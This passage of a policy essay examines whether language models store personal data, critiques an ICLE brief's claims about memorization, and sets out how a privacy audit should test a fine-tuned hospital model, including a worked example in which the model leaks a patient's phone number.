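*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, makes the most general case against treating models as stores of personal data. It argues that models encode probabilities rather than records, rarely memorize personal information, and create privacy risks mainly through their outputs and how people use them. On this view, regulators should focus on disclosure and misuse. The brief adds that American privacy law already works this way. The health-privacy law HIPAA, for example, mainly governs healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and penalizes improper use or disclosure of patient information.

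ICLE is right that a plausible statement about somebody doesn't prove memorization, but its evidence that memorization is rare is weaker than it looks. It cites researchers who confirmed only 604 memorized outputs among more than 600,000 from GPT-2, or about 0.1%. They checked only 1,800 selected outputs by hand, so the figure is a lower bound. ICLE also groups phone numbers with highly predictable text, although only their format is predictable. It says narrative prose rarely reappears, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered nearly all of several famous novels from one chatbot.

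The strongest reply is that a model can hold a particular text without resembling a database. Cooper, who takes no side on whether AI models infringe copyright, describes memorized data as "stored in some form" in the weights. The EDPB and the Munich court reach compatible conclusions by asking whether somebody can extract the information. Measuring only typical outputs would miss text that a determined person could extract from downloadable weights. A low average rate also doesn't protect the few patients whose details the model reveals.

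ICLE's approach wouldn't excuse a hospital whose chatbot gives one patient's diagnosis to another. The hospital has disclosed the diagnosis, whatever the model contains.

### What only training records can settle

Getty lacked evidence of where Stability had trained its model, and Like Company lacked evidence that Google had trained on its articles. Testing the model could not have supplied that evidence in either case. Training records can show whether an item was in the data, how many copies there were, where the developer got them, and when and where training took place. They can also show whether the developer removed an item before retraining, but even complete and accurate records can't show what the model memorized. An auditor should check that the records are complete and that the model they describe is the one in use.

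Developers' public disclosures rarely replace these records. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for this summary, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they collected the most content. A newspaper may learn from the summary that a developer crawled its website, but not which articles the developer used or whether the model memorized them.

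Some developers also report memorization tests, as Google did for VaultGemma. To judge privacy from these tests, a reader needs the same figures for text that was not in the training data, and separate results for personal details.

### What an audit report should contain

Whoever commissions an audit should demand the complete outputs, including failures, and a report that covers these points:

| Item | What to state |
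|---|---|
| Claim | The exact item and model version, and whether the claim concerns membership, memorization, extraction, a collection or a capability |
| Access | Outputs, probabilities, weights or training data, and whether web search, databases and filters were on |
| Controls | How the auditor chose them before seeing scores, and how they compare with the tested item |
| FPR | The rate, the number of controls behind it, and how many items the auditor tested |
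| Prevalence | The likely share of members among the screened items, and the precision that follows |
| Query budget | Every prompt tried, the number of attempts, the cost and the number of successes |
| Negative results | What the test failed to find, and how much memorization it could have detected |

For the last item, the auditor can repeat the test on a deliberately overtrained copy of the model, as Stibbe and colleagues did.

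### A worked audit

Suppose Jonas Weber complains that a hospital's letter-writing assistant gave his mobile number to a temporary employee and said that Weber has epilepsy. The hospital fine-tuned an open model on letters about 20,000 patients and randomly held out letters about another 5,000.

To reproduce the complaint, the auditor disconnects the assistant from the web and the patient database, then repeats the employee's prompt. The prompt contains Weber's name, his date of birth and a drug prescribed for both epilepsy and migraine. The assistant still produces the number and the diagnosis, so neither came from a live search.

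The training set contains 12 letters about Weber, nine of them with his mobile number, so the auditor doesn't need a statistical test to establish that his data was in the training set.

The fine-tuned model gives Weber's number a probability of 4% and ranks it above 9,999 random numbers with the same prefix. About two of 20,000 patients' numbers could rank first by luck. But the original open model gave Weber's number a probability of about one in 100 million, and luck can't plausibly explain a four-million-fold increase. The fine-tuned model therefore memorized the number. An employee would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 74 attempts.

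The model mentions epilepsy in 62% of its answers about Weber. The auditor runs the same prompt for 399 held-out patients who take the same drug, and for 59 of them the model mentions epilepsy at least as often. The p-value is (1 + 59) / 400, or 0.15, so the audit hasn't shown that the model memorized the diagnosis rather than inferred it from the drug.

To check whether the model reveals other patients' mobile numbers, the auditor tests 600 random patients from the training set and 600 held-out patients, with 100 attempts each. The model gives the correct number for six of the first group and none of the second. This suggests that it would reveal the numbers of about 1% of the 20,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.2%, or roughly 70 to 430 patients).

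**Conclusion.** The model isn't anonymous under the EDPB's test, because the likelihood of obtaining Weber's number is far from insignificant. The auditor recommends that the hospital withdraw the model, remove Weber's letters from the training set and phone numbers from the remaining letters, fine-tune the original open model again, and repeat the tests. Retraining won't stop the assistant from guessing diagnoses, so the hospital also needs to restrict what the assistant tells employees about named patients. The auditor reports that the search for other patients covered only mobile numbers, used one form of prompt and stopped after 100 attempts, so more patients could be affected.
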